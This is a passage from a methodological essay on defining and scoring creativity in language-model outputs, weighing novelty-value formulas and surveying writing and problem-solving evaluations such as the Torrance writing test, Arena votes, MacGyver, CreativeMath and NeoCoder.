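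Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, calculate a creativity score as the mean of novelty and utility, and report feasibility separately. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o in several ways to solve three open-ended problems: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, cutting peak electricity demand, and bringing separate social groups together. Each method produced ten solutions per problem, which ten PhD students and an AI judge scored.

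The paper also reports novelty and utility separately, so readers can try combining them with a different rule. On the social problem, the AI judge gave a method that improves a solution step by step 0.810 for novelty and 0.280 for utility, and gave a single plain prompt 0.675 and 0.370. The step-by-step method scores higher on the mean (0.545 to 0.522) but lower on the product (0.227 to 0.250). These products use averages over ten solutions, and multiplying within each solution first could give somewhat different figures. The students gave the two methods the same mean, 0.550, so I wouldn't read much into the gap under either rule.

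Averaging novelty and value makes most sense after a filter has removed candidates that are useless or unoriginal, when the remaining question is how much of one to trade for the other.

### The product and its zero

Simonton argues in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* that multiplying novelty and usefulness fits the definition of creativity better than adding them, because an idea that entirely lacks one then scores zero, however well it does on the other. Under addition, a reinvented wheel and a cinder-block aeroplane would both count as extremely creative. Simonton notes that the argument requires each quality to be measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like height or weight.

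Ordinary rating scales don't meet this condition. The lowest rating on a 1–10 scale is 1, so the cinder-block aeroplane, with 10 for novelty and 1 for value, scores 10 × 1 = 10. That beats a modest idea rated 3 on both, which scores 9. Starting the scale at 0 fixes this example, but raters may still give 0 to the worst idea in the batch even if it has some value. They may also not mean that an 8 is twice as good as a 4.

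The effect of moving the zero is easy to work out. Subtracting c points from a novelty score n and a value score v turns the product into

(n − c)(v − c) = nv − c(n + v) + c²

so the idea with the larger total loses more. Idea A's total is 11 and idea B's is 8. Taking one point off the scale therefore costs A three points more than B, and A's lead was only two. Adding points has the opposite effect, and a product of ratings on a scale from 101 to 110 would rank ideas almost exactly as the mean does. Standardised scores, which measure distance from the average, are worse still. An idea two units below average on both counts gets the same product, 4, as an idea two units above.

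Multiplying novelty by value is easier to justify when both are proportions. Novelty could be the share of people who did not give a particular answer, and value the share of trials in which that answer works. A product of zero then means that everyone gave the answer or that it never works. A product of 0.45 means there is a 45% chance that a random person would not have given the answer and that it works on a random trial.

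Simonton's later *Defining Creativity* moves in this direction with the formula c = (1 − p)u(1 − v), where p is the idea's initial probability, u is its final utility and v is the creator's prior knowledge of that utility. The factor 1 − v represents surprise. The score is zero if any factor is zero, but 1 − p hardly separates rare ideas from very rare ones. With the frequencies from the brick survey as p, this factor is 0.80 for doorstop, 0.95 for bookend and 0.99 for pigment, so it would be only slightly higher for a one-in-a-million idea than for pigment. An evaluator who has only the finished answer also can't estimate v.

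Multiplying novelty by value can also produce dramatic results from a weak assumption. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argues in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* that the creativity of language models has a mathematical upper limit. The University of South Australia (2025) gave the limit as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and said that such models would never rival the most creative people. PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* explains the reasoning, which starts from single words. "Mat" is an effective ending for "The cat sat on the…" because it is probable, and it lacks novelty for the same reason. The limit depends on assuming that novelty is always 1 minus effectiveness (e), so that their product, e(1 − e), peaks at 0.25, where both equal 0.5.

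Under the mean, the same assumption of a strict trade-off between novelty and utility gives every possible answer 0.5. The ceiling follows from the assumption and the rule for combining the scores, not from any model's output. The assumption also looks wrong for whole answers. On the bridge problem, the students gave the best of Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's methods 0.69 for novelty and 0.67 for utility. Ratings are not probabilities, but these add up to 1.36, and under a strict trade-off the sum should be about 1.

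### The gate

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, built a gate after finding a serious fault in the Divergent Association Task, a popular novelty test. A person lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is the average distance between the embeddings of the first seven valid words. Nakajima and colleagues gave the task to 15 language models, and no family of models scored higher at any setting than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database.

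Their conditional version adds a cue word, and the ten nouns must differ from each other but still relate to the cue. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "coalition" and "whole", among others. The scoring works as follows:

1. For each of 539 cues, compute novelty as before, from the distances among the first seven valid words.
2. Compute appropriateness as the average similarity between those words and the cue.
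3. Keep a model only if its average appropriateness is significantly higher than that of random nouns (at the 0.001 level).
4. Rank the remaining models by average novelty.

Every model passed the gate at every setting, so it excluded only the random nouns and the final ranking of models depends on novelty alone. Smaller, faster models generally ranked above larger ones, whose answers stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training large models to follow instructions and be safe makes their answers more conservative. The scoring rule also contributes, because extra relevance doesn't improve a model's rank once it has passed the gate.

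The test is also easy to pass. At the middle setting, even the model closest to the random nouns was about 2.5 standard deviations above them. Because the test applies to a model's average, a model that ignored the cue one time in ten would almost certainly still pass, and its irrelevant lists would probably raise its novelty score. Applying a threshold to each answer avoids this. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's search method for research hypotheses drops any candidate that scores below 50 out of 100 for grounding before ranking the rest.

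Gates suit tasks where value is close to yes-or-no, such as whether a repair holds or a program runs. Where value comes in degrees, the result depends heavily on the threshold. Idea B, for example, wins with a threshold of 4 and fails with a threshold of 5. Evaluators should set the threshold before they see any scores and publish the share of answers that pass.

### Separate scores

Nakajima and colleagues also plot novelty against appropriateness and mark the Pareto front, the models that no other model beats on one measure without scoring lower on the other. Small and large models both lie on it, so the plot supports saying that the two groups make different trade-offs, but not that either is more creative overall. Ideas A and B would both be on the front too.

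PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a review that treats originality, usefulness and overall creativity as separate criteria. The review covers 17 experiments, published between January 2022 and January 2025, that compared human ideas with AI ones. The models are old by now, but separating the criteria lets a reader see which quality accounts for a difference between human and AI ideas.

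Separate scores also show disagreements that a combined score can hide. In *Universe of Thoughts*, the students' creativity scores correlated with the AI judge's at 0.71 across 27 combinations of method and problem. The correlation was 0.48 for utility and 0.22 for novelty, so a reader who saw only the combined figure would overestimate how much the students and the judge agreed on novelty.

The drawback of separate scores for novelty and value is that someone with money for only one idea still has to weigh the two. Comparisons of models rarely need a single winner, so separate scores are the safest default there.

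### Whether value belongs in the score

All the combined scores assume that value is part of creativity. Hills and Bird's *Creativity Without Value* (2018), the source of the failed torture device example, disputes this with cases from the history of science. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri tried and failed to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. His work had no good effect on later mathematics, yet historians recognise its creativity. William Herschel, who discovered Uranus, also thought that the Moon resembled the English countryside and that the Sun had inhabitants. Hills and Bird find it unrealistic to credit the discovery to creativity and the mistaken ideas to some other trait, when the same powerful imagination produced both.

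They add that we can recognise creativity without assessing value. Their example is the Britannia Bridge of 1850, whose iron tubes increased the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. I think this is their weakest case. The tubes impress us partly because they were strong enough to carry trains, which is value in Livingston's sense of an effective means to an end.

Hills and Bird are more persuasive on Kant. "Original nonsense" shows at most that creativity requires more than novelty, and the other requirement could be something besides value. They propose imagination, together with having many ideas and the motivation to carry them through. Their later *Against creativity* concludes that creativity has instrumental value at most, and that greater creativity often conflicts with producing anything worthwhile.

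Defenders of value have several replies. *Creativity and Imagination* grants that even original nonsense has some merit because it shows some intellectual activity, but argues that this merit is far too small to explain how highly people value creativity. David Novitz denies that a method of torture can be creative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ad hoc. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, locates the value in the process, not the product, and defines creativity as a kind of successful exploration. Such exploration always has epistemic value, the kind that knowledge and understanding have. On this view, a worthless theory could still come from a creative process, presumably if its maker learned something along the way.

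Evaluators need some test of fit whether or not creativity requires value. Anyone who drops value from the definition, as Hills and Bird do, needs another way to exclude noise. Hills and Bird use imagination, and Weisberg counts any novel product as creative if someone made it intentionally, but evaluators can't check either condition from a finished text. The random nouns beat every model because the novelty score had no such check. Anyone who accepts Hills and Bird's view should still prefer a gate or separate scores to a mean or product, which would count extra value as extra creativity.

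Simonton multiplies novelty and utility by a third factor, surprise, with each scored between 0 and 1. An idea that follows entirely from existing expertise has no surprise and therefore no creativity, however new and useful it is. He compares two explanations of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction explained the result within classical physics, and Einstein's special relativity explained it with equivalent equations. Simonton counts the two as equally novel and useful, and attributes relativity's greater creativity to surprise. A defender of two criteria can reply that relativity was also more novel, because it dropped premises that the other explanation kept. A third factor also creates practical problems, since surprise needs its own true zero and three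 middling scores of 0.5 multiply to just 0.125.

### How people weigh the two parts

People who rate creativity without a formula still combine novelty and usefulness, and researchers can estimate the weights. *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?* (Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues, 2015) did this with 18 raters and about 5,000 ideas, some for using everyday objects and some for completing drawings. According to the summary in *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022), the standardised coefficients were 0.75 to 0.81 for novelty and 0.26 to 0.32 for usefulness. These coefficients give the change in creativity ratings for a typical-sized change in novelty or usefulness. Usefulness mattered little among common ideas and much more among novel ones.

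Multiplying novelty by value gives a similar pattern, since each extra point of value raises the product by the novelty score. The gate of Nakajima and colleagues fits the pattern less well, although they cite Diedrich's study for their emphasis on novelty. They use appropriateness only as an initial check, whereas Diedrich's raters seem to have cared about usefulness mainly once they found an idea new.

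The weights also depend on the task. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues had 121 people rate 48 uses for a table or a shoe and 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities. The participants rated novelty and usefulness first, and learned only at the end that they would rate creativity as well. After excluding careless or incomplete responses, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each person:

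| Ideas | Average weight of novelty | Average weight of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Urban projects | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The weights varied widely between people. The standard deviation of the usefulness weight for objects was 0.33, so usefulness probably counted slightly against an idea for many people. People who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, gave novelty more weight for objects and usefulness more weight for projects, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.20). The project weights are less reliable than the object weights because each person's regression used only ten proposals.

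These differences can change a ranking. If the two scales have similar spreads, the object weights put idea B ahead of idea A, 2.24 to 1.68, while the project weights put A ahead, 2.92 to 2.48. An evaluator who wants a weighted score should therefore estimate the weights from overall creativity ratings on the same kind of task, made by raters similar to the people who will use the ideas.

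## Defining creativity in creative writing

Evaluators can't test a story's value the way they can test whether a shoe will hold a door open, or argue for it from evidence as they can for a plan to help a declining city. A story's value depends on what it does for readers, who want different things, such as comfort, a puzzle or an unfamiliar voice. Evaluators therefore have to rely on personal taste for the value half of the definition, and can easily end up judging whether the story is good, or whether they liked it, instead of whether it is creative.

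*Know Your Author* (2026) tested whether readers rate a story lower when they think an AI wrote it. Participants rated a story of about 200 words from 1 to 7 for creativity, originality, enjoyment and how likely they were to recommend it. The four ratings were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the answers to several questions move together, was 0.918 out of a maximum of 1, which implies an average correlation of about 0.74 between pairs of ratings. The study also reports the average of the four ratings as a single index, so a fresh story and a merely pleasant one could get the same score.

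The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, measures a work's creativity by the collective judgement of experts in the field. The experts are given no list of criteria, so "creative" means whatever they take it to mean. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) follows this approach for 427 stories from an experiment on human–AI collaboration, using one overall creativity rating as its main measure. The method is only as good as the judges, and the evaluator has to accept their taste.

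### A checklist for experts

The best-known alternative to a single rating is a checklist. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapts an older test by the psychologist Paul Torrance, which scores people's ideas for fluency (how many), flexibility (how varied), originality and elaboration (how detailed). Eight specialists, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, proposed 126 measures of these qualities in short stories. The researchers grouped the measures into 14 yes/no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

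Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with master's degrees, applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve were from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve more from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots. The researchers had the models expand their drafts until the lengths roughly matched. Three experts read each story without knowing its author and gave a reason for every answer, for a total of 2,016 answers. The table shows the share of "yes" answers, averaged here under Torrance's four headings.

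| Heading | What the questions ask about | *New Yorker* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Pacing; balance of scene and summary; figurative language; ending; coherence | 92% | 11% | 38% | 44% |
| Flexibility | Range of perspectives; balance of inner life and outward action; turns that surprise and still fit | 84% | 12% | 19% | 29% |
| Originality | Theme; freedom from cliché; form | 77% | 2% | 24% | 10% |
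| Elaboration | A believable world; developed characters; subtext | 81% | 9% | 23% | 27% |
| All 14 | | 85% | 9% | 28% | 30% |

The experts agreed moderately on individual questions, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They agreed more on how many questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all 14 questions and counting the passes.

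That total mostly measures literary craft. Torrance's fluency meant the number of ideas, but here it covers pacing and endings. Only three questions concern originality and a fourth concerns surprising turns, so a polished story with nothing new in it could pass the other ten. Originality was the weakest category even for the *New Yorker* stories. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the total, but on originality GPT-4 earned 26 of 108 possible "yes" answers and Claude only 11. The experts' personal preferences agreed with the total rather than the originality answers, as they ranked Claude second almost twice as often as GPT-4.

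Novelty alone did not impress the experts. One said the almost random events in a GPT-4 story gave it "a vague form of originality" but found the story "thoughtless".

The test provides little evidence of whether a model can invent a plot, because the prompt supplied one. Repeatedly expanding the models' stories may also have harmed their pacing. Chakrabarty and colleagues also warn that their questions favour Western literary fiction. The question about endings, for example, counts against work in the tradition of the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who deliberately denied audiences a satisfying resolution.

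The pass rates describe models from early 2023, and researchers have since reused the questions on newer ones. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes them among eight tasks used to test 17 models. AI judges answer the questions, and novelty is measured separately from quality and diversity. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) has AI reviewers score the 14 points independently and checks whether the scores reduce to a single measure of general quality.

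### Formulas for novelty, surprise and diversity

Counting passes mixes originality with craft, so another approach measures each part of creativity with its own formula. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) gave 60 people and 60 models three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and asked for a creative story of at most five sentences. They told participants to avoid the obvious storyline, in this case stamping a letter and sending it. Removing unusable stories left 431.

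Their formulas rely on semantic distance, which is small between "stamp" and "letter" and large between "organ" and "empire". If D is the average distance between the main words of a text, then:

- novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all the stories)|
- surprise = 2/(F − 1) × Σ |D(sentence i) − D(sentence i − 1)|, where F is the number of sentences
- diversity of meaning = the average distance between the story and every other story written from the same three words

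The human stories scored higher on all three. The models also repeated phrases far more often. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

The first two formulas, for novelty and surprise, do not quite match their names, and neither includes a reader's expectations. The novelty formula takes the absolute difference, so a story whose words are unusually close in meaning scores as high as one whose words are unusually far apart. A dull paragraph entirely about petrol pumps could count as novel. The surprise formula, as printed, compares how spread out the words' meanings are in one sentence with how spread out they are in the next, so a leap from a wedding to a shipwreck would score zero if both sentences were equally varied.

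Ismayilzada and colleagues report that their measures agree with expert ratings of creativity, but nearly all of the agreement comes from the third formula, diversity of meaning. In a regression predicting the experts' ratings from six measures, diversity of meaning had a coefficient of 0.56, surprise had 0.09, and novelty had −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experts gave higher ratings to stories unlike the others in the pool, which is novelty in the ordinary sense. Because half of the writers were language models producing similar stories, the diversity measure also favoured writers who didn't write like a language model.

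People asked to rate the parts of creativity separately may not judge them independently. The experts scored creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness separately, but the correlations between the scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, so the researchers analysed only the creativity ratings.

### Judging one phrase at a time

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard definition to single expressions. It counts an expression as creative if it makes sense on its own, fits its context and strikes the reader as unusual, surprising or otherwise original. "He tended at cloud finger" fails the first condition. "Despite being sad" fails the second if the sentence before it reads "Alice felt great". Value here means making sense and fitting the context, which is much narrower than being good. The second condition still allows deliberate oddity in surreal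 writing.

Saakyan and colleagues recruited 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words, 50 from fiction in *The New Yorker* and 50 written by the OLMo models, whose training text is public. About three writers judged each highlighted expression, giving 8,618 judgements of 2,783 expressions. The researchers then calculated how rare each expression was in the training text, which contains trillions of words.

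The writers judged the rarest quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity nearly doubled the odds of a creative verdict. But the 9% success rate among the rarest expressions was only slightly higher than the rate across all judgements, where the writers found an expression novel about 7% of the time. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses everyday words, for showing the narrator's emotional distance. GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was extremely rare but did not fit its context. Rarer expressions were less likely to fit in the OLMo passages, but rarity made no difference to fit in the human passages.

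The professional writers worked from one definition but mostly judged different expressions creative, so they disagreed more than the published statistic suggests. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.78 for novelty, using a version of kappa that stays high when nearly every answer is "no". Writers who each marked 7% of expressions at random would score about 0.74. Among the rarest expressions, only 9% of judgements were "creative", but 21% of expressions were judged creative by at least one of the three writers. The two figures would be equal if the writers always agreed, and the second would be 27% if no two writers ever chose the same expression.

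In a smaller follow-up, expressions written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the odds of being judged creative that human expressions had. Each model wrote only five passages, and the confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from roughly 0.28 to 0.94, so the true gap could be large or slight. Judging a story phrase by phrase also cannot detect a stale plot if the sentences are striking.

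### Votes and leaderboards

The most visible rankings of AI writing do not define creativity. Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, bases its creative-writing ranking on votes for creative-writing prompts. Wang and colleagues use this ranking as their reference for human judgement of creativity. Sam Paech's EQ-Bench and a story-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur use language models as graders, with written rubrics. A rubric can list originality separately, but an overall rank combines it with the other criteria.

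Preference votes and creativity ratings measure different things. Someone may vote for a story because it is longer, follows the prompt better or has a happier ending, and general ability probably helps a model with all of these. One story wins even if both are stale. A voter who sees only one pair also can't tell whether the winning model writes nearly the same story for everyone.

Saakyan and colleagues tested which qualities people favor in creative writing, using 450 comparisons from Arena and 450 by expert writers. They had GPT-5 count the novel expressions and the ill-fitting ones in each text. A higher rate of novel expressions clearly predicted the experts' choices, but its link to the Arena votes was weaker and of borderline significance. Arena voters avoided texts with more ill-fitting expressions, though this result is less secure because GPT-5 was poor at finding them.

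In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) offer an explanation for the gap between how much people like a piece of writing and its artistic value. They describe kitsch as work that triggers stock emotions through a competent, conventional surface and communicates little else. Training language models to predict likely words favors conventional prose, and tuning them on people's preferences then rewards mass appeal. On this account, a preference leaderboard scores models on something close to what their developers trained them for.

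Klinge and colleagues paired ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with ten that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. They showed 101 participants four definitions of kitsch and asked each to apply the one they agreed with most.

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Judgements that the AI story was kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85% |
| Easy to take in | 71% |
| Niche taste | 42% |
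| Bad art | 32% |

Readers in all four groups enjoyed the AI stories more, at 67% overall, and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the groups. But their verdicts on creativity differed by more than 50 percentage points depending on the definition. The participants chose their own definitions, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and ten pairs from one 2024 model is a small sample. Still, asking people only which story they enjoyed would not have revealed the disagreement about creativity.

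Preference votes are a defensible measure of one part of creativity. Abraham proposes defining a creative idea as one that is novel and satisfying. Most stories are written for readers, so their votes are decent evidence of whether a story is satisfying.

### Expert and lay readers

Experts and lay readers often judge the same kind of writing in opposite ways. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections of stories with ratings from 101 readers. In one collection, lay readers comparing a small model's stories with those of average writers preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time. Experts who had applied the Torrance writing test preferred the AI text 2.2% of the time, but they were comparing AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of expertise.

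Two studies remove this problem by giving both groups the same texts. Ismayilzada and colleagues had two graduate students in psychology with creative-writing experience rate the five-sentence stories, and collected ratings for 273 of them from 96 lay readers. On a five-point scale, the trained pair rated the human stories more creative than the AI ones (3.58 to 2.33), while the lay readers rated the AI stories more creative (3.65 to 2.45). The lay readers had received definitions of creativity, novelty, surprise and effectiveness, and they correctly identified the author as human or AI 81% of the time, so neither missing definitions nor ignorance of who wrote what can explain the reversal. Their ratings rose with the number of different words in a story and fell when a story was unlike the others. AI stories were longer, so length may account for part of their advantage.

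The larger study is Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 writers also judged one another's work against the models', and so did 516 college-educated general readers. In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Converted from the published odds ratios, the shares of judgements that favoured the AI excerpt for writing quality are:

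| AI excerpts | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompt with examples | 27% | 57% |
| After training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The expert readers preferred the human writing in the first round but switched to the AI writing once its clichés were gone. Their first choices therefore show a dislike of a recognisable AI style, not a fixed preference for human work. Neither round measured creativity, however. The readers judged writing quality and closeness to the original author's style, and closeness is almost the opposite of novelty, since a perfect imitation of Margaret Atwood has nothing new in its style.

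The general readers hardly agreed about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 in the first round and 0.12 in the second, against 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts. Averaging such answers gives a stable figure for the group but describes few of its members. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) similarly objects that majority votes on creativity can erase systematic and meaningful disagreement. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters gave human stories an average originality score of 3.13 and AI stories 3.18. Such close averages could reflect indifference or opposing tastes that cancel out.

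Lay and expert judges also gave different reasons for their preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that lay judges often cited flow, clarity and whether a text was "easier to follow", while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images and sentence structures. When the researchers interviewed 21 of the expert writers and told them they had sometimes preferred AI work, some came to see the purpose of writing as lying in process and intention rather than in the quality of the text, which is close to Hills and Bird's view of creativity.

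Experts have more authority on novelty than on value, because they have read more stories to compare a new one with. That experience doesn't make other readers wrong to enjoy a clear story with a warm ending. A publisher looking for a popular serial should therefore ask its likely readers about value, even if it asks editors whether the idea is new.

### One plot, three questions

Suppose raters read the following plot. After her father's death, a woman discovers that he had paid a neighbour to play chess with her every Sunday since she was a lonely eight-year-old. She goes next door to end the arrangement. The neighbour hands her his bank statements, which show that the payments stopped nine years ago.

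Suppose that in another version the neighbour hands her a bill for nine years of unpaid games, and in a third he has turned into a heron.

An evaluator could measure how unpredictable an ending is by stopping 40 readers before the last sentence and asking what happens next. If 12 foresee the stopped payments, that ending has a surprisal of 1.7 bits. If one foresees the bill, that ending's surprisal is 5.3 bits. Nobody is likely to foresee the heron, because nothing in the plot leads to it, so it is the least predictable of the three.

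Whether a rater finds a story original depends on the stories they already know. Romantic comedies often feature bought affection that turns out to be real, and characters in literature have turned into birds since at least Ovid. The bill probably has the fewest predecessors, but a rater who has never read a myth might choose the heron as the most original.

*Do you prefer it?* Most readers would probably choose the original ending, which is kind, easy to follow and moving in a familiar way. Some would choose the bill because it leaves them to decide whether the neighbour is cruel or joking.

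Each question can therefore favour a different ending, and a leaderboard could rank any of the three winners as the most creative. Saakyan and colleagues require an expression to fit its context. Applied to plots, this condition would rule out the heron unless earlier scenes had prepared for it.

### What a definition for writing must specify

A definition has to specify which part of the writing it covers, because a phrase, a plot, a style or a form can be new while the others are conventional. It should also exclude whatever the prompt supplied, such as the plots in the Torrance writing study or the content and style in the imitation study. If it includes surprise, it has to specify both a reader and a point in the story, as in "unpredictable to regular readers of short fiction before the final scene".

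Value is the hardest part of creativity to define. The studies use the word for at least three things: making sense in context, literary craft and enjoyment. Making sense in context can be a minimum requirement, because readers who disagree about taste can often still agree that a detail has no connection to the rest of the story. Craft and enjoyment need their own scores, with a description of whose taste those scores represent.

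For plots, such a definition might read: "A plot is creative to the extent that regular readers of short fiction have not met its central situation before and do not foresee its main turns, provided that the turns make sense to them afterwards." Under this definition, the plot about the bill is more creative than the one about the stopped payments, even if most of these readers would rather read the second.

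## Defining creativity in problem-solving

Many problems, unlike stories, have a clear test of whether a solution works, such as a correct total, a program that runs or a door that stays open. The test covers most of the value half of the definition, so evaluators of problem-solving concentrate on novelty, which they usually define as departure from the solution people would normally use. Their scoring rules differ on what counts as normal, and some "creativity" benchmarks don't score novelty at all.

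### Unusual uses for ordinary objects

The psychologist Karl Duncker studied functional fixedness, the habit of seeing objects only in their usual roles, with a problem that researchers still use. A person gets a candle, a box of thumbtacks and some matches, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that wax doesn't drip onto the table below. The neat solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People miss this because they see the box only as a container for the tacks.

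Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *MacGyver*, built their benchmark to provoke this habit. They had GPT-4 write problems in three steps:

1. Write an everyday problem for a setting such as a campsite, with a list of available objects.
2. Add a property to an object, such as a break or a leak, that rules out the previous solution.
3. Add objects that the solution probably doesn't need, as distractions.

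Three people then judged whether each problem was solvable and, if so, whether solving it efficiently meant using an object for a goal it was not designed for. For example, sweeping the floor with a broom is conventional, but using the broomstick to reach a high place is unconventional. The three agreed well on whether a problem needed an unconventional use, with a kappa of 0.77. They judged 1,306 of the 1,683 problems solvable, and 1,073 of those needed an unconventional use.

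The label "unconventional" describes the problem, and novelty does not affect an answer's score. An answer is correct if it gives a workable plan, efficient or not, or if it rightly explains that the problem has no solution. The design is based on the assumption that ordinary plans will fail.

On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time and GPT-4's answer 62.4%. Six other models scored between 35.5% and 52.7%. Tian and colleagues concluded that every model lagged behind people, but the gap between people and GPT-4 is well within sampling error. GPT-4 gave a workable plan more often than people did (60.3% of the problems against 55.2%). People scored higher overall because they more often explained correctly why a problem was unsolvable (9.9% of the sample against 2.1%), which is a useful skill but hardly a sign of creativity.

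Researchers who reuse MacGyver have inherited this scoring. Lu, Liu and colleagues had to add conventional solutions written by AI to compare creative answers with uncreative ones. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) included MacGyver among ten creativity tests, but an AI judge scored the answers only for feasibility and efficiency. Between the smallest and largest untrained models, efficiency rose from 3.35 to 4.36, while feasibility barely changed, from 2.86 to 2.93. A model could raise either score by proposing an ordinary plan that works.

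The Alternative Uses Task sets no goal that would rule out obvious answers, so evaluators have to judge novelty when they score the responses. They can ask raters to score each use separately for originality, surprise and utility. Utility is a weak test because a use only has to be possible and doesn't have to solve a problem. Raters judge novelty against what they already know, while evaluators who count answers compare each use with what other respondents said.

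Recent results suggest that separate ratings are useful. Deshpande and colleagues asked models for five uses per object and had an AI judge score creativity and coherence. Creativity rose from 2.50 for the smallest model to 3.37 for the largest, while coherence, already high, rose only from 4.57 to 4.88. In the persona experiment by Moon and colleagues, flexibility (how many different kinds of use appear) rose by 49.5%, while the overall creativity rating rose by only 13.9% and 98.5% of the answers remained valid.

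### Correct first, then different

Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked more strictly, so evaluators can discard the incorrect ones and measure novelty among the rest. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, using CreativeMath, a collection of competition problems and the solutions that enthusiasts had posted on a website. They tested ten models on 400 problems. A model saw a problem with one or more known solutions and had to produce a different one. All three AI judges had to accept the new solution as correct, and at least two had to judge it novel.

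Under the judges' definition, a solution was different if it used a fundamentally different method, took significantly different intermediate steps, relied on different assumptions, covered a broader class of problems, or was notably simpler or more complex. The last condition is generous, since a solution could meet it by adding a pointless detour.

| Model | Correct | Correct and novel | Novel share of correct solutions |
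|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8% | 48.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% |

GPT-4o had the highest published score of the ten models on MATH, a standard test of competition problems, but about half of its correct solutions in this study repeated a known approach. The models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the distinction between solving a problem and solving it in a new way is still informative.

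The correctness check could pass a faulty argument that ended with the right number, because the judges were told to check whether the new solution led to the same result as the known ones, which the model had already seen. Such an argument might well look novel.

Ye and colleagues also report that about 95% of the novel solutions differed from every human solution in the collection, and take this as a sign that models can go beyond existing human knowledge. Most of that figure follows from the design. The 400 problems had only 605 known solutions, and each problem was tested once for every number of known solutions the model could be shown, from one to all of them. In 400 of the 605 test cases, the model had therefore seen every known solution, so any novel answer automatically differed from all of them. If novel answers were spread evenly over the cases, about 85% of those in the other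 205 differed from the solutions held back. That is still high, but there was usually only one held-back solution to differ from.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, who are a different team from the one that collected the film plots, made a stricter comparison with computer programs. Their dataset, NeoCoder, has 199 programming-contest problems at the easiest level, with 30 correct human programs for each. Their method, denial prompting, works as follows:

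1. GPT-4 solves the problem.
2. GPT-4 lists the techniques in its solution, such as a for loop or a hashmap (a structure for looking up stored values).
3. The researchers pick one technique at random and forbid it.
4. The process repeats up to five times, and the bans accumulate.

The model under test then solves the problem with a given number of bans. The first part of its score, called convergent creativity, is

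(1/N) × Σ [uses no forbidden technique] × [passes every test]

where N is the number of problems and each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The second part, called divergent creativity, asks how much of the solution lies outside the techniques in the 30 human programs. The final score, NeoGauge, requires both. In one example, GPT-4's first program was correct but used only familiar techniques. After one ban, it used unfamiliar techniques and got the answer wrong. Neither program counted as creative.

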